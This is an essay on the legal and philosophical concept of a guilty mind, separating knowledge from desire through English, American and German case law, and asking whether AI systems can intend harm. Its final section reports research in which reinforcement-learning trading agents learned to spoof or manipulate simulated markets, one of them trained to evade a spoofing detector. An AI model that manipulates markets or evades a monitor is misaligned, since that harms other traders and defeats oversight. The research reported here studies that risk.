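# Knowledge and desire in a guilty mind, and whether a machine can want to cause harm

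## The two parts of a guilty mind

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that makes a person deserve blame or punishment for a harmful act. For most crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both mens rea and the actus reus, or "guilty act". People make a similar distinction in everyday moral judgment. They resent being shoved more than being bumped by someone who stumbled, even when the bruise is the same. These concepts were developed for human beings, and lawyers, philosophers and psychologists now ask whether they also fit artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can trade shares or carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and which sometimes cause harm. Much of the difficulty concerns desire, because many writers will say that a machine has information about the harm it is going to cause, but far fewer will say that it wants the harm.

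### Guilty act and guilty mind

In *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, the psychologists Giffin and Lombrozo begin with two fires. Annette lights a small fire in her backyard, intending it to spread to her neighbour's house, and it does. Blane lights a fire of the same size to clear some brush, and it accidentally spreads and burns his neighbour's house. Their physical actions and the damage are the same, but under the Californian statutes that Giffin and Lombrozo cite, Annette could be guilty of arson and face three to eight years in jail. Blane could be guilty only of unlawfully causing a fire, and could face at most six years, or perhaps only a fine.

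Judges did not always care about the difference. Early English law aimed to prevent blood feuds through quick compensation, so a man who killed his neighbour's sheep had to replace it whether or not he meant to kill it. According to Giffin and Lombrozo, states of mind began to matter more once courts turned from compensating victims to punishing wrongdoers, and once the medieval church, whose doctrine opposed punishing people who did not deserve it, gained influence over the law. Some offences still require no guilty mind. For example, a driver can get a speeding ticket even if her speedometer broke through no fault of her own. The question of a machine's state of mind therefore comes up only when somebody wants to blame the machine or apply an offence that requires a guilty mind.

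For some offences, whether someone has committed the guilty act depends on what they believed and intended, as well as on what they physically did. The legal philosopher Duff shows this in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. Suppose a man puts sugar in his aunt's tea, believing it to be poison and intending to kill her. He has committed the act of attempted murder, but without that belief and intention he would only have sweetened her tea. For such offences, we can't establish that a machine committed the guilty act without also considering its mind.

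### Knowing and wanting

The philosophers Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, divide the guilty mind into a conative component, wanting to cause harm, and an epistemic component, knowing that the act will cause it. In the clearest cases an agent has both. They say it is "much more controversial" to ascribe desires to machines, so their own experiment, on a robot that pollutes groundwater, deals mainly with knowledge. They reason that, on some accounts, being aware of a consequence just means having information about it, which a machine can have. It is harder to find an equally undemanding account of desire. Even about knowledge they are cautious, since people might prefer to say that a machine "calculates" or "predicts" a harm, and keep "knows" for humans.

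Ordinary people seem to require both parts before they will say that someone meant to do something. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes an experiment by Malle and Joshua Knobe in which 132 students read a story about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a film. The experimenters varied whether David wanted to see the film and whether he had heard that tails meant going. When he had both the desire and the belief, 81% of students said that he tried to make the coin land on tails, compared with 21% when he had only the desire and 31% when he had only the belief. These were undergraduates judging a trivial case, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but the share fell steeply when either part was missing.

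Philosophers explain the difference between the two components by direction of fit, an idea they usually trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to separate belief-like states, such as suspecting and expecting, from desire-like ones, such as wishing and hoping. A belief should match the world. If Maria believes the bakery is open when it is shut, she is mistaken and ought to give up the belief. If she wants the bakery to be open when it is shut, she has made no mistake. The bakery would have to open for her to get what she wants, and she may try to make that happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands.

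People still disagree about what the comparison literally means. One proposal is about what ought to fit what. Another is about causes, so that a desire is a state that tends to bring the world into line with it. The causal version is awkward for the study of machines, because a thermostat's setting also brings the room into line with it. A thermostat is goal-directed, in that it adjusts its behaviour to bring about a certain result, but hardly anyone would blame it for wanting the room to be hot. AI agents are goal-directed in far more complicated ways, and writers often describe them in the vocabulary of desire without meaning everything those words usually imply. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, defines agents by their tendency to bring about particular states of affairs, but adds that it uses words like "want" only in a "purely behaviorist sense". Used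 that way, the words describe what the systems do, and people disagree about whether such behaviour also gives them the conative part of a guilty mind.

### Desire, intention and motive

Three words crowd together on the conative side, and the cases turn on keeping them apart. Malle and Nelson list three differences between a desire and an intention:

- A desire can be for anything, including the weather or somebody else's conduct, while an intention is always to do something oneself.
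- An intention normally comes out of reasoning that combines desires with beliefs. A desire normally goes into that reasoning and need not come from any.
- Someone who intends to act has committed himself to acting. Someone who merely wants a result has not.

A man may want his neighbour's barking dog dead for years without intending to kill it. He forms that intention when he decides to put out poison. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the same three contrasts to classify the explanations people give when an AI system is involved in a harm.

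A motive is the reason someone acts on an intention, and it is usually a further desire. The man with the poison may want a quiet night, or revenge on the dog's owner. Someone can fully intend harm and still have an acceptable motive. Giffin and Lombrozo mention the person who kills an attacker in self-defence. She kills intentionally, but her reason reduces or removes the moral condemnation. Proof that an agent intended a harm therefore doesn't establish how bad the agent's will was, and the same would be true of a machine.

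### End, means and side effect

An agent who knowingly causes harm can relate to that harm in three ways. For example, a man might drill into a shared wall at six in the morning and wake the woman next door.

In the first version, he hates her and drills because he wants her to suffer, so her misery is an end he wants for its own sake. In the second, he bears her no grudge but would like to rent her flat, and he thinks she will leave if she loses enough sleep, so her misery is a means of getting the flat. In the third, he has a shelf to put up before work, and he drills even though he knows the noise will wake her. Her misery is a side effect that he accepts.

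We can tell the versions apart by supposing that she was away that night. The first two men have failed and will have to try again, but the third has his shelf and has lost nothing. The categories can overlap, since a man may want the flat and also enjoy her misery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often want the same thing both for itself and for what it leads to.

Lawyers call the first two versions direct intention. They call the third oblique intention, Jeremy Bentham's term, when the harm is close to certain. Malle and Nelson think this term is a mistake. A dentist knows that her patient will feel pain, but she only anticipates the pain, and most people would be uncomfortable saying that she intends it. Malle and Nelson still think that someone who foresees a grave harm and fails to prevent it can deserve a great deal of blame, but not for intending it. Courts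 have graded such cases in more than one way.

The third version looks like the easiest for a machine to fit, because it requires knowledge of the harm but no desire for it. It still involves some desire, since the man with the drill wanted a shelf. A machine that "accepts" a harm as a side effect must likewise in some sense be aiming at something else, so a sceptic about machine desire can object here too.

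### Inferred desire and genuine desire

An inferred desire is one that an observer ascribes to an agent on the evidence of conduct, knowledge or words. A genuine desire is one that the agent really has. The woman behind the wall cannot look into the driller's mind, so she infers that he wants her gone from the hour, the number of holes and something he muttered on the stairs. If she is right, the desire is both inferred and genuine, because calling a desire inferred describes the evidence for it, not whether it exists. He may instead be putting up a shelf and being tactless, in which case the desire is inferred but not genuine. Or he may want her gone and hide it so well that nobody ever suspects, in which case the desire is genuine but not inferred.

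Giffin and Lombrozo point out that judges and jurors reach the vast majority of their decisions by inferring what was in a defendant's mind, and that they need not believe her account of what she intended. People routinely infer each other's desires from behaviour, so the fact that observers only infer a machine's desires this way is a poor argument against its having any.

Duff doubts that even human minds fit the picture many judges assume, in which minds are private and everyone else must infer them from outward behaviour. He compares this with a doctor inferring measles from a rash. The doctor can do so because people have observed the virus and the rash together many times, and she could in principle test for the virus. Nobody has observed another person's mind alongside that person's behaviour, so on this picture each of us is generalising from a single case, our own. Asking the other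 person does not help, because speech is more behaviour. Brain scans do not help either, because a researcher can find out which brain state is pain only if she already has some other way of telling when a person is in pain. Duff concludes that the picture is wrong, not that other minds are unknowable. He notes that we ordinarily report seeing one man hit another, whereas on this picture we could see only a hand meeting a chin.

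The point about brain scans also applies to machines. Engineers can measure everything inside an AI system, but before they can find a desire there, someone has to decide what would count as one. Desire is also harder to establish in a machine than in a human defendant. Jurors assume that a human defendant has desires and ask only which ones. Whether a machine has any is an open question, so conduct that would be ample evidence of one desire rather than another in a person may be weak evidence that a machine has desires at all. Philosophers have tied desire to action, to pleasure, to seeing something as good and to several other things. Two broader positions, and a method of prediction that underlies one of them, are enough to start with.

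The intentional stance is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares it with two other stances. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics to predict a diver's path through the air. An observer taking the design stance relies on what a thing's parts are for, and predicts that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. An observer taking the intentional stance predicts that a chess program will move its queen out of danger because it "wants" to keep the queen and "believes" that it is under attack. The observer can use this stance purely as a method, without accepting that the program wants anything.

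Interpretationism takes that further step, holding that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein describe a system's desires as the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. What the system is like inside does not directly matter. One objection is that thermometers might then have beliefs and desires. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists such as Dennett reply that ascribing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and with a thermometer it does not. Interpretationism leaves little difference between inferred and genuine desire, though an observer who sees too little of the behaviour can still get a desire wrong.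 Dennett also accepts that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there is then no fact about which desire the system "really" has, which would be a problem for a court that had to decide.

Representationalism is the view that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent something and play the right causal role. On this view, behaviour is only evidence of beliefs and desires, so two systems could act alike even if only one of them wanted anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. An interpretationist would say he has beliefs because of how he lives, while a representationalist would say it depends on what is going on inside him. For a guilty mind, the causal role matters as much as the representation. A robot might contain a state that represents polluted groundwater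 and use it to avoid polluting. The same representation would be part of a desire to pollute only if it moved the robot towards polluting.

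## The bomb on the aircraft: harm foreseen but not wanted

A man hides a bomb in a crate of cargo, insures the crate for far more than it is worth and ships it on a passenger flight. He wants the insurance money and knows that everyone on board will die when the bomb goes off in mid-air, but he would be just as pleased if they all survived. He has the full epistemic part of a guilty mind but seems to lack the conative part. Almost nobody thinks he should escape a murder conviction, but lawyers disagree about why.

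In ordinary speech, a person intends a result when he acts in order to bring it about, and in that sense the bomber doesn't intend to kill anyone. *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (Law Commission, 2005), a consultation paper by the body that reviews English law, treats him as the classic reason for broadening "intention" to include oblique intention. American drafters instead gave his state of mind a separate name.

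### Four grades of fault

The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), an article in the Rutgers law review, the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its rules on culpability. New Jersey's version, in the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2022), is almost word for word the same. Section 2.02 lists four states of mind, and a prosecutor must prove one of them for each material element of a crime, except in minor violations and some strict-liability offences. Where the element is a harmful result, such as a death, the tests are as follows.

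| Grade | Test | Version of the aircraft case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is his "conscious object" to cause the result | He wants his wife dead, and she is on the flight |
| Knowledge | He is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it | He wants the insurance money and knows that the passengers will die |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He sets the timer for an hour after landing, knowing that the flight often runs late |
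| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk, but is not | A freight clerk loads the crate without wondering why it ticks |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so the clerk is not negligent in this sense if most careful clerks would have missed the ticking too. One act can fall under two grades, as when the man who wants his wife dead kills her purposely and the other passengers knowingly.

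Only purpose requires anything like a desire for the harm. The phrase "conscious object" avoids the word "desire", but a draft code for Washington, DC used it. CCRC's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code*, by the city's Criminal Code Reform Commission, defined purpose as what a person "consciously desires" to cause. The commission's example of knowledge, in the *Second Draft of Report No. 2*, is a children's rights campaigner who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She is practically certain that the night guard will die, but she would prefer not to hurt him.

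Under the Code, proof of a higher grade also satisfies any lower one, and recklessness is enough where a statute names no state of mind. Unless the statute requires purpose, therefore, a prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant aimed at the harm. An agent that foresaw harm without wanting it could meet the other three tests, if it could be "aware" of things in the sense the Code requires. Its aims would still matter in one respect, because whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on why the person took it. A pilot who lands in thick fog because a passenger is having a heart attack takes the same risk as one who is late for a party, but only the second is likely to count as reckless.

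The knowledge test has a gap. If the bomber knows that half of all devices like his fail, he is no longer practically certain that anyone will die. On a literal reading he is then only reckless, although the Code does treat a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. An English code drafted in 1989 had the same problem. The Law Commission addressed it by asking what would happen if the man succeeded in his main purpose. He cannot destroy the cargo in mid-air without killing the crew, so under that test he intends their deaths, whatever the odds that the bomb will work.

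### Hyam, Moloney and Woollin

English judges had to deal with the question case by case. In *Hyam* (1974), Mrs Hyam set fire to the house of a romantic rival, Mrs Booth, and two of Mrs Booth's children died. Mrs Hyam said she had only meant to frighten her rival. The trial judge told the jury that she had the necessary intent if she knew it was highly probable that the fire would cause death or serious injury. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, upheld her conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority each gave a different test. One required high probability, another thought probability was enough, and the third would have accepted a serious risk.

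Lord Hailsham, one of the majority in *Hyam*, discussed the bomb on the aircraft in that case. As Duff recounts, he denied that foreseeing a probable result is the same as intending it, since a surgeon may know that an operation will very probably kill her patient without intending the death. But he held that a person does intend the "inseparable consequences" of what they set out to do, and he counted the passengers' deaths among these.

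Duff complains that nobody has explained what makes a consequence inseparable. Lilienthal and Ahmad (2022), in *Criminal Intent and the Ruthless Risk-Taker*, report a contrast Duff drew elsewhere. Someone who cuts off a man's head can't deny intending to kill him, because cutting off a head is killing, but someone who drinks a bottle of whisky may be sure of a hangover without intending to have one. The aircraft case falls somewhere between the two. Blowing up a plane is not in itself killing people, since the plane might have been empty, but nobody can blow up a full one in flight and leave the passengers alive.

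The next leading case, the House of Lords' *R v Moloney* (1985), concerned a young soldier who had been drinking with his stepfather after a family party. They raced to see who could load a shotgun faster. The soldier won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did, killing him. He said it had never occurred to him that he might hurt anyone. The trial judge had used a textbook definition under which a man intends whatever he foresees as probable, whether or not he desires it. The Lords rejected that definition and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Lord Bridge wrote that foresight "belongs, not to the substantive law, but to the law of evidence". On this view, a juror may infer what a defendant intended from what he foresaw, much as she might infer from a fingerprint that he had been in the room, but foresight and intention remain different things.

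Lord Bridge then gave an example that points the other way. A man running from pursuers boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester, the last place he wants to be. Lord Bridge says the man clearly intends to travel there, because it is a "moral certainty" that he will arrive. That seems to leave nothing to infer. Duff asks what a jury is supposed to infer when it moves from certain foresight to intention. It can't be a desire for the result, because the judges insist that intention is distinct from desire, and it can't be foresight, because the jury starts from that.

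The current test comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious harm. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. Lord Steyn held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and the court replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It approved, with one change of wording, a direction that the Court of Appeal had written in *Nedrick* (1986), which concerned another fatal house fire. Under that direction, if a defendant was not aiming at death or serious injury, jurors may not find that he intended it unless they are sure that it was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen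 intervention, and that he appreciated this.

The bomber on the aircraft easily meets this test, but a terrorist may not meet it if he gives a warning so that everyone leaves the building and the bomb then kills a bomb disposal officer. Lord Steyn accepted that consequence, pointing out that a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

Lawyers still argue about whether foresight of a virtual certainty is a form of intention or only evidence of it, and Lord Steyn's speech supports both answers. He treated it as a form of intention when he wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He also changed the word "infer" in the direction to "find", which makes foresight sound less like evidence of something else. But the direction also supports the view that foresight is only evidence, because it tells jurors when they are not entitled to find intention and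 never that they must find it.

The Court of Appeal took the narrower reading in 2003, in a case where a group of youths threw a boy off a bridge into a wide river after he had told them he couldn't swim. According to a case note by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), the court held that *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of law equating foresight of a virtual certainty with intention. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) describes the law in the same way, and a review of all the homicide offences is under way. The best description of the present rule is that a jury may find intention from such foresight but doesn't have to. The foresight is still more than ordinary evidence, because without it a jury can't convict a defendant of murder when he was aiming at something else.

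Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, two criminal law scholars whom the Law Commission cites, object that nobody has said when a jury should decline to make the finding. One likely case is an example that Lord Goff put to the House of Lords. A father is trapped by fire in an attic with his two small daughters, who are too frightened to jump. He throws one of them from the window to the crowd below, expecting her to be badly hurt, and she dies. Even if he were virtually certain of the injury, few jurors would want to call him a murderer. The Law Commission's 2005 paper describes the jury's freedom in such cases as "moral elbow-room". The Commission also found this puzzling, because judges tell jurors to ignore motive, yet a father and a bomber with the same foresight differ mainly in what they were trying to achieve. The elbow-room lets jurors consider what the defendant wanted while calling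 it intention. The Commission suggested doing this more openly, through an express rule that nobody intends a result which it was his specific purpose to avoid.

### Accepting a death: the Berlin street race

German lawyers recognise three kinds of intent. A man who shoots his wife has intent of the first degree if he is aiming to kill her. The aircraft bomber has intent of the second degree because he is sure of the deaths, whether or not he wants them. The third kind, conditional intent or *dolus eventualis*, sets a lower threshold than the English rule. It covers someone who sees a death only as possible and goes ahead anyway, and it is enough for a murder conviction.

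A careless person may also see that a death is possible, so the courts must distinguish him from a killer. The standard definition, which the online journal HRRS reproduces from a later judgment, requires both knowledge and will. The person must recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result of what he is doing, and he must approve of it or at least reconcile himself to it for the sake of his goal, even if he would rather it did not happen. A consciously negligent person sees the same possibility but trusts seriously, not just vaguely, that all will be well. The distinction matters because negligent killing carries at most five years in prison, while murder carries life.

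In 2016 two men raced each other through the centre of Berlin. One of them drove through a red light at more than 140 km/h, hit a car crossing the junction and killed its driver. In February 2017 the Berlin Regional Court convicted both men of murder. Bautze notes in *Am Limit* that no German court had convicted street racers of murder before.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned the verdicts in March 2018 (*4 StR 399/17*), partly because the lower court had placed the men's intent too late. A killer must have the intent when he does whatever causes the death, but the lower court had found it at the moment the men entered the junction, when neither could still have avoided a crash. The judges also wanted a closer look at the danger to the drivers themselves. A man who realises that a collision might kill him has a strong reason to trust that there won't be one, so his awareness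 of that danger is evidence against the will element. The lower court could not rely on generalisations about what such drivers think.

The second trial also ended in murder convictions. In June 2020 the BGH upheld the conviction of the man who had hit the car and overturned the other racer's (*4 StR 482/19*). This time it accepted that a driver's view of the danger to himself can vary with the kind of accident he imagines. He might, for instance, be prepared to hit a small car side-on while trusting that he won't meet a lorry. The Federal Constitutional Court let the conviction stand in December 2022 (*2 BvR 1404/20*) and held that the courts could use the same fact as evidence of both knowledge and will.

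Some German scholars, including Ingeborg Puppe, would drop the will element from intent. In her view, a person who knowingly creates a sufficiently grave danger to life acts with intent, whatever his attitude to the outcome. The Berlin judgments give this view some support, because the judges inferred the driver's will largely from how dangerous his driving was and from his knowledge of that danger, and they established his knowledge in the same way. "Trusting that all will be well" also sounds at least as much like a belief as an attitude of the will.

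Defenders of the will element can reply that it has practical effects. In 2018, the danger to the drivers themselves counted in their favour because of what it suggested about their attitude, and a 2021 judgment in the Omnilex database repeats that the danger of an act is an important sign of intent but never the only one that matters. Even so, the "will" required is minimal. The racer need not have wanted anyone dead. It is enough that he would rather accept a death than lose the race. So on either view, German courts can convict someone of murder without showing that he desired the death.

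### Crimes that need an aim

Other offences are harder to commit by knowledge alone. Suppose the bomb on the aircraft fails to explode, and a court must decide whether the man attempted to kill the passengers. In the mid-1970s, as Duff relates, the English Court of Appeal held that an attempt requires a "decision" to bring the result about, even if foresight of a probable result might be enough for murder itself. A reason for the stricter rule is that when there is no death to hold someone responsible for, the aim may be all that connects the act to the crime, as with the nephew who put sugar in his aunt's tea believing it to be poison.

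The American drafters kept purpose as the normal requirement for attempt, but they made an exception that covers the bomber. A textbook section on attempt, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, explains that a person can be guilty of attempting to cause a result she believes will occur, even if causing it isn't her object. If a woman plants a bomb on a plane to kill her husband and somebody defuses it, she has attempted to murder him and every other passenger she believed would die. The textbook adds that it is less clear whether she is guilty of attempting to murder the other passengers at common law, the law that judges have made without a code.

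Legislators also require purpose when the conduct is often lawful or excusable and the aim makes it criminal. In 1947 an English court quashed the conviction of a man named Steane for doing acts likely to assist the enemy, with intent to assist the enemy. He had acted under duress, and the judges held that a jury need not conclude that he intended to help merely because he knew he would. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords thought that a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl under sixteen could deny intending to assist unlawful sex, even if the doctor knows that the prescription will make it easier. Spoofing, the offence of placing a market order with the intention of cancelling it, also requires purpose, because traders routinely cancel honest orders.

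Judges have not applied this consistently. A year after *Hyam* they considered the case of Lynch, who had driven IRA gunmen to a killing because they would have shot him if he refused. Lord Morris said that a person in that position acts "most unwillingly but yet intentionally". Steane had also acted under threat, and it is hard to find one meaning of intention that fits both men.

Genocide depends on the accused's aim more than almost any other crime does. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines it as killing or certain other acts committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". International tribunals have generally read this to mean that the accused must aim to destroy the group. On this reading, a general who shells a town to capture its port, knowing that most of a small minority living there will die, is not guilty of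 genocide, because he did not aim to destroy the group. He may still be guilty of war crimes or crimes against humanity. Some scholars think the requirement is too strict for subordinates. An officer who cares only about his promotion, but carries out killings he knows to be part of a genocidal plan, arguably belongs in the same category as the people who drew up the plan.

### Whether purpose is worse than knowledge

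Lord Diplock thought that the two states of mind deserve equal treatment. In *Hyam* he argued that someone who desires an evil consequence and someone who acts "knowing full well" that it is likely are both willing to produce it. Lilienthal and Ahmad note that Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, two founders of modern English legal theory, had already counted results that a person foresees as likely among those he intends.

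Two German examples in the Law Commission's 2005 paper make a fair test because both men kill for insurance money. One shoots his wife to collect on her life insurance. The other burns down his farm for the fire insurance, certain that his paralysed grandmother will die upstairs. He is fond of her and regrets her death. The husband is paid only if his wife dies, while the farmer would be paid even if his grandmother escaped. It is hard to believe that the farmer deserves much less blame, because he knew she would die and decided that the money was worth more to him than her life. His fondness for her does little to reduce his blame, and some people would think it makes him more blameworthy.

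On the other side, people often point to agents who foresee harm and do nothing wrong, such as surgeons, dentists and the father at the attic window. Many philosophers explain these cases by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. The doctrine also requires a good enough reason for causing the harm, and the bomber's fraudulent insurance claim is not one. These examples show that foreseen harm is sometimes easier to justify than intended harm, but not that it is less bad when nothing justifies it.

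A better argument for treating purpose as worse is that the man who wants his wife dead will look for another way to kill her if the plan fails. The insurance bomber, like the man who only wanted his shelf up, loses nothing if the passengers miss the flight. The husband is therefore more dangerous to that particular victim, which may justify a longer sentence or closer supervision, but this concerns future danger more than blame for what he has already done. The insurance bomber is dangerous too, since he may kill whoever happens to be on the plane the next time he needs money.

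Some moral theories of blame put more weight on hostility towards the victim, and their supporters may still judge the wife-killer worse than the man who merely accepted the deaths. But for unjustified killing, the case for treating the two alike seems stronger, and English, German and American law all allow the bomber to be convicted of murder. The same reasoning doesn't extend to crimes such as genocide, or Steane's offence of assisting the enemy, where the aim is a large part of what legislators meant to punish.

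## The trading program: an offence that requires purpose

Traders on electronic exchanges constantly cancel orders, which is usually legal. The exception in American law is spoofing, which Congress outlawed in 2010 and defined as making a bid or offer with "the intent to cancel" it before execution. A bid is an order to buy, an offer is an order to sell, and an order is executed when somebody trades against it.

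Arson investigators can see the burnt house before they ask what anyone intended, but they may see nothing wrong in a case of spoofing until they know the trader's aim. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses Yavar Bathaee's term "basis intent" for offences that depend on the actor's reasons in this way. When a program places and cancels the orders, it can be unclear whether an offence has taken place at all, as well as who is guilty.

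### One round of copper trades

In 2011 the commodities trader Michael Coscia used software to trade copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a decision by the federal appeal court for the Seventh Circuit, describes one round of his trading. The prices are in the exchange's own units, and the smallest possible move is 5.

1. He offered five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price.
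2. He placed large bids at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. Demand seemed to be growing, the price rose, and he sold his five contracts at 32755.
3. He bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed large offers, for 184 contracts in all, at 32770 and then 32765. Now supply seemed plentiful, the price fell, and he bought five contracts at 32750.
4. He immediately cancelled the large orders.

He had gained the smallest possible price move on five contracts in about two-thirds of a second. His software repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks and earned him $1.4 million.

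A lawful trader, Nadia, might also use a program. She offers five contracts at 32755 and places large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750 because a customer wants a lot of copper at those prices. Her five contracts sell. A moment later the price of copper drops in London, and her program cancels the bids because they are now too high. The exchange's record of her orders could match the first half of Coscia's round exactly. It would show that nobody sold to either trader's large bids, but not what would have happened if somebody had. Nadia would have had the copper she wanted, while Coscia would have been stuck with a large position at a price he had pushed up himself.

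The order of events can sometimes rule out spoofing. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gives two sequences of the same eight actions. In one, a trader buys shares, places three low bids, sells the shares and cancels the bids. In the other, the trader places a bid and cancels it, sells, places two more bids, buys, and cancels those two bids. Only the first looks like spoofing, because the trader's own bids were holding up the price when it sold. In the second, the trader had no bids open when it sold and two open when it bought, so any false demand would have raised the price it had to pay. But Nadia's case shows that a suspicious sequence can still be innocent.

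A spoofer can also try to look like Nadia. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof a simulated market with orders that resembled legitimate market making, in which a trader stands ready both to buy and to sell. According to Byrd, the researchers had trained it against a spoofing detector, so avoiding detection was part of its task.

### How the jury could find Coscia's aim

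Coscia had commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy", and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. The software cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually some milliseconds), when the small orders had filled completely, or when somebody began to fill the large orders.

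The last of these is the hardest to explain innocently. A trader who wants copper has no obvious reason to withdraw her bid because someone has started selling to her. When officials asked Coscia why he had no similar rule for the small orders, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that it reduced his risk and that he had thought this was common sense. His lawyer argued that the orders were real because anyone quick enough could trade against them.

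Coscia also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, which is a good reason not to treat a high cancellation rate as proof of spoofing. The prosecution had better evidence in the difference between his large and small orders, which could be seen only over many rounds of trading. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders and only 0.08% of his large ones. A compliance director from another exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. A study cited by the court found that only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

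The jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit held that a rational jury could easily have found that he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The judges accepted that prosecutors usually have to prove a state of mind with circumstantial evidence. They also explained why the law does not prohibit stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A trader who places one wants it to execute if the price falls that far, whereas Coscia, in their view, never wanted his large orders to execute.

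The distinction is slightly less clear than the judges suggested, because Coscia's software also cancelled orders on conditions. But one condition was that a short time had passed, so cancellation was certain from the start unless another trader acted very quickly.

The aim that the offence requires is also odd, because it concerns what the trader himself will do next. To convict Coscia of spoofing, the prosecution did not have to prove that he wanted anyone to lose money, or even that he had moved the market. A witness from one trading firm put its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Coscia could have been guilty of spoofing even if those losses were a side effect he never thought about. The jury also convicted him of fraud, which does require an intent to defraud.

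No person decided individually on any of the more than 450,000 large orders, but the judges still wrote of Coscia's intent when he placed them. This makes sense because he had decided in advance how the software would treat every such order, and then switched it on. The software was his tool and its design was evidence against him, so nobody had to ask whether the software itself had an aim.

### When a program learns to spoof

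A program might also learn to use a decoy when nobody has asked for one. The legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, whom Ashton cites, use the term "hard AI crime" for a case where a program learns, without instruction, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it with the necessary state of mind. Byrd's experiments produced such a case in a simulated stock market.

The market contained 1,010 simple trading programs, ten of which predicted prices from the pattern of open orders. Byrd added one that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Its reward was its trading profit, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It learned to spoof, although Byrd did nothing to steer it towards spoofing. Its average profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000, depending on the size of its orders,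 while an honest strategy that Byrd had written by hand made about $500. Most of the money came from the ten programs that used open orders to predict prices. A restricted version could only buy, sell or wait, so it had no open orders to cancel. It did not spoof, and it made a few hundred dollars.

Byrd identified spoofing with a detector trained on a hand-written spoofer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learning program's trading scored 0.755 on average, compared with 0.842 for a hand-written spoofing strategy and zero for the honest one. The result shows that the program produced the pattern of spoofing, but not whether it intended to spoof. Byrd had also given the program a ready-made action that cancelled an old bid and placed a new one just under the current price.

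*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested a program that was given no ready-made manipulation strategies. The program chose only how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps, and it had to start and finish owning nothing. In the simulated market, small trades move the price almost as much as large ones, so a trader can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell in bigger lots without pushing it all the way back down. The program found profitable manipulation of this general kind without knowing how prices worked, though not when prices were very volatile. It used real trades, not spoofing. Because moving the price was the only reliable way to make money in this task, Byrd's experiment is better evidence that a program may come to manipulate a market even when it could profit honestly.

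Byrd's program arguably intended to cancel its bids. The bids helped it only as long as nobody executed them, and Byrd suspects that its rare but catastrophic losses came when somebody did. The test that separated Coscia from Nadia puts the program on Coscia's side.

The program's workings suggest otherwise. For each situation and each available action, it kept an estimate of how much reward would follow. The situations were combinations of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had orders open. When it placed a bid, nothing inside it represented the later cancellation, let alone another trader being fooled. It placed the bid because that action had a high estimate, which came from the profit that had tended to follow it in training. An interpretationist, who ascribes aims wherever they explain behaviour well, might still say that the program meant to cancel. A representationalist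 would look for an internal state that stood for cancelling and would probably not find one. A more sophisticated system that planned several moves ahead would be a better candidate for having that intention.

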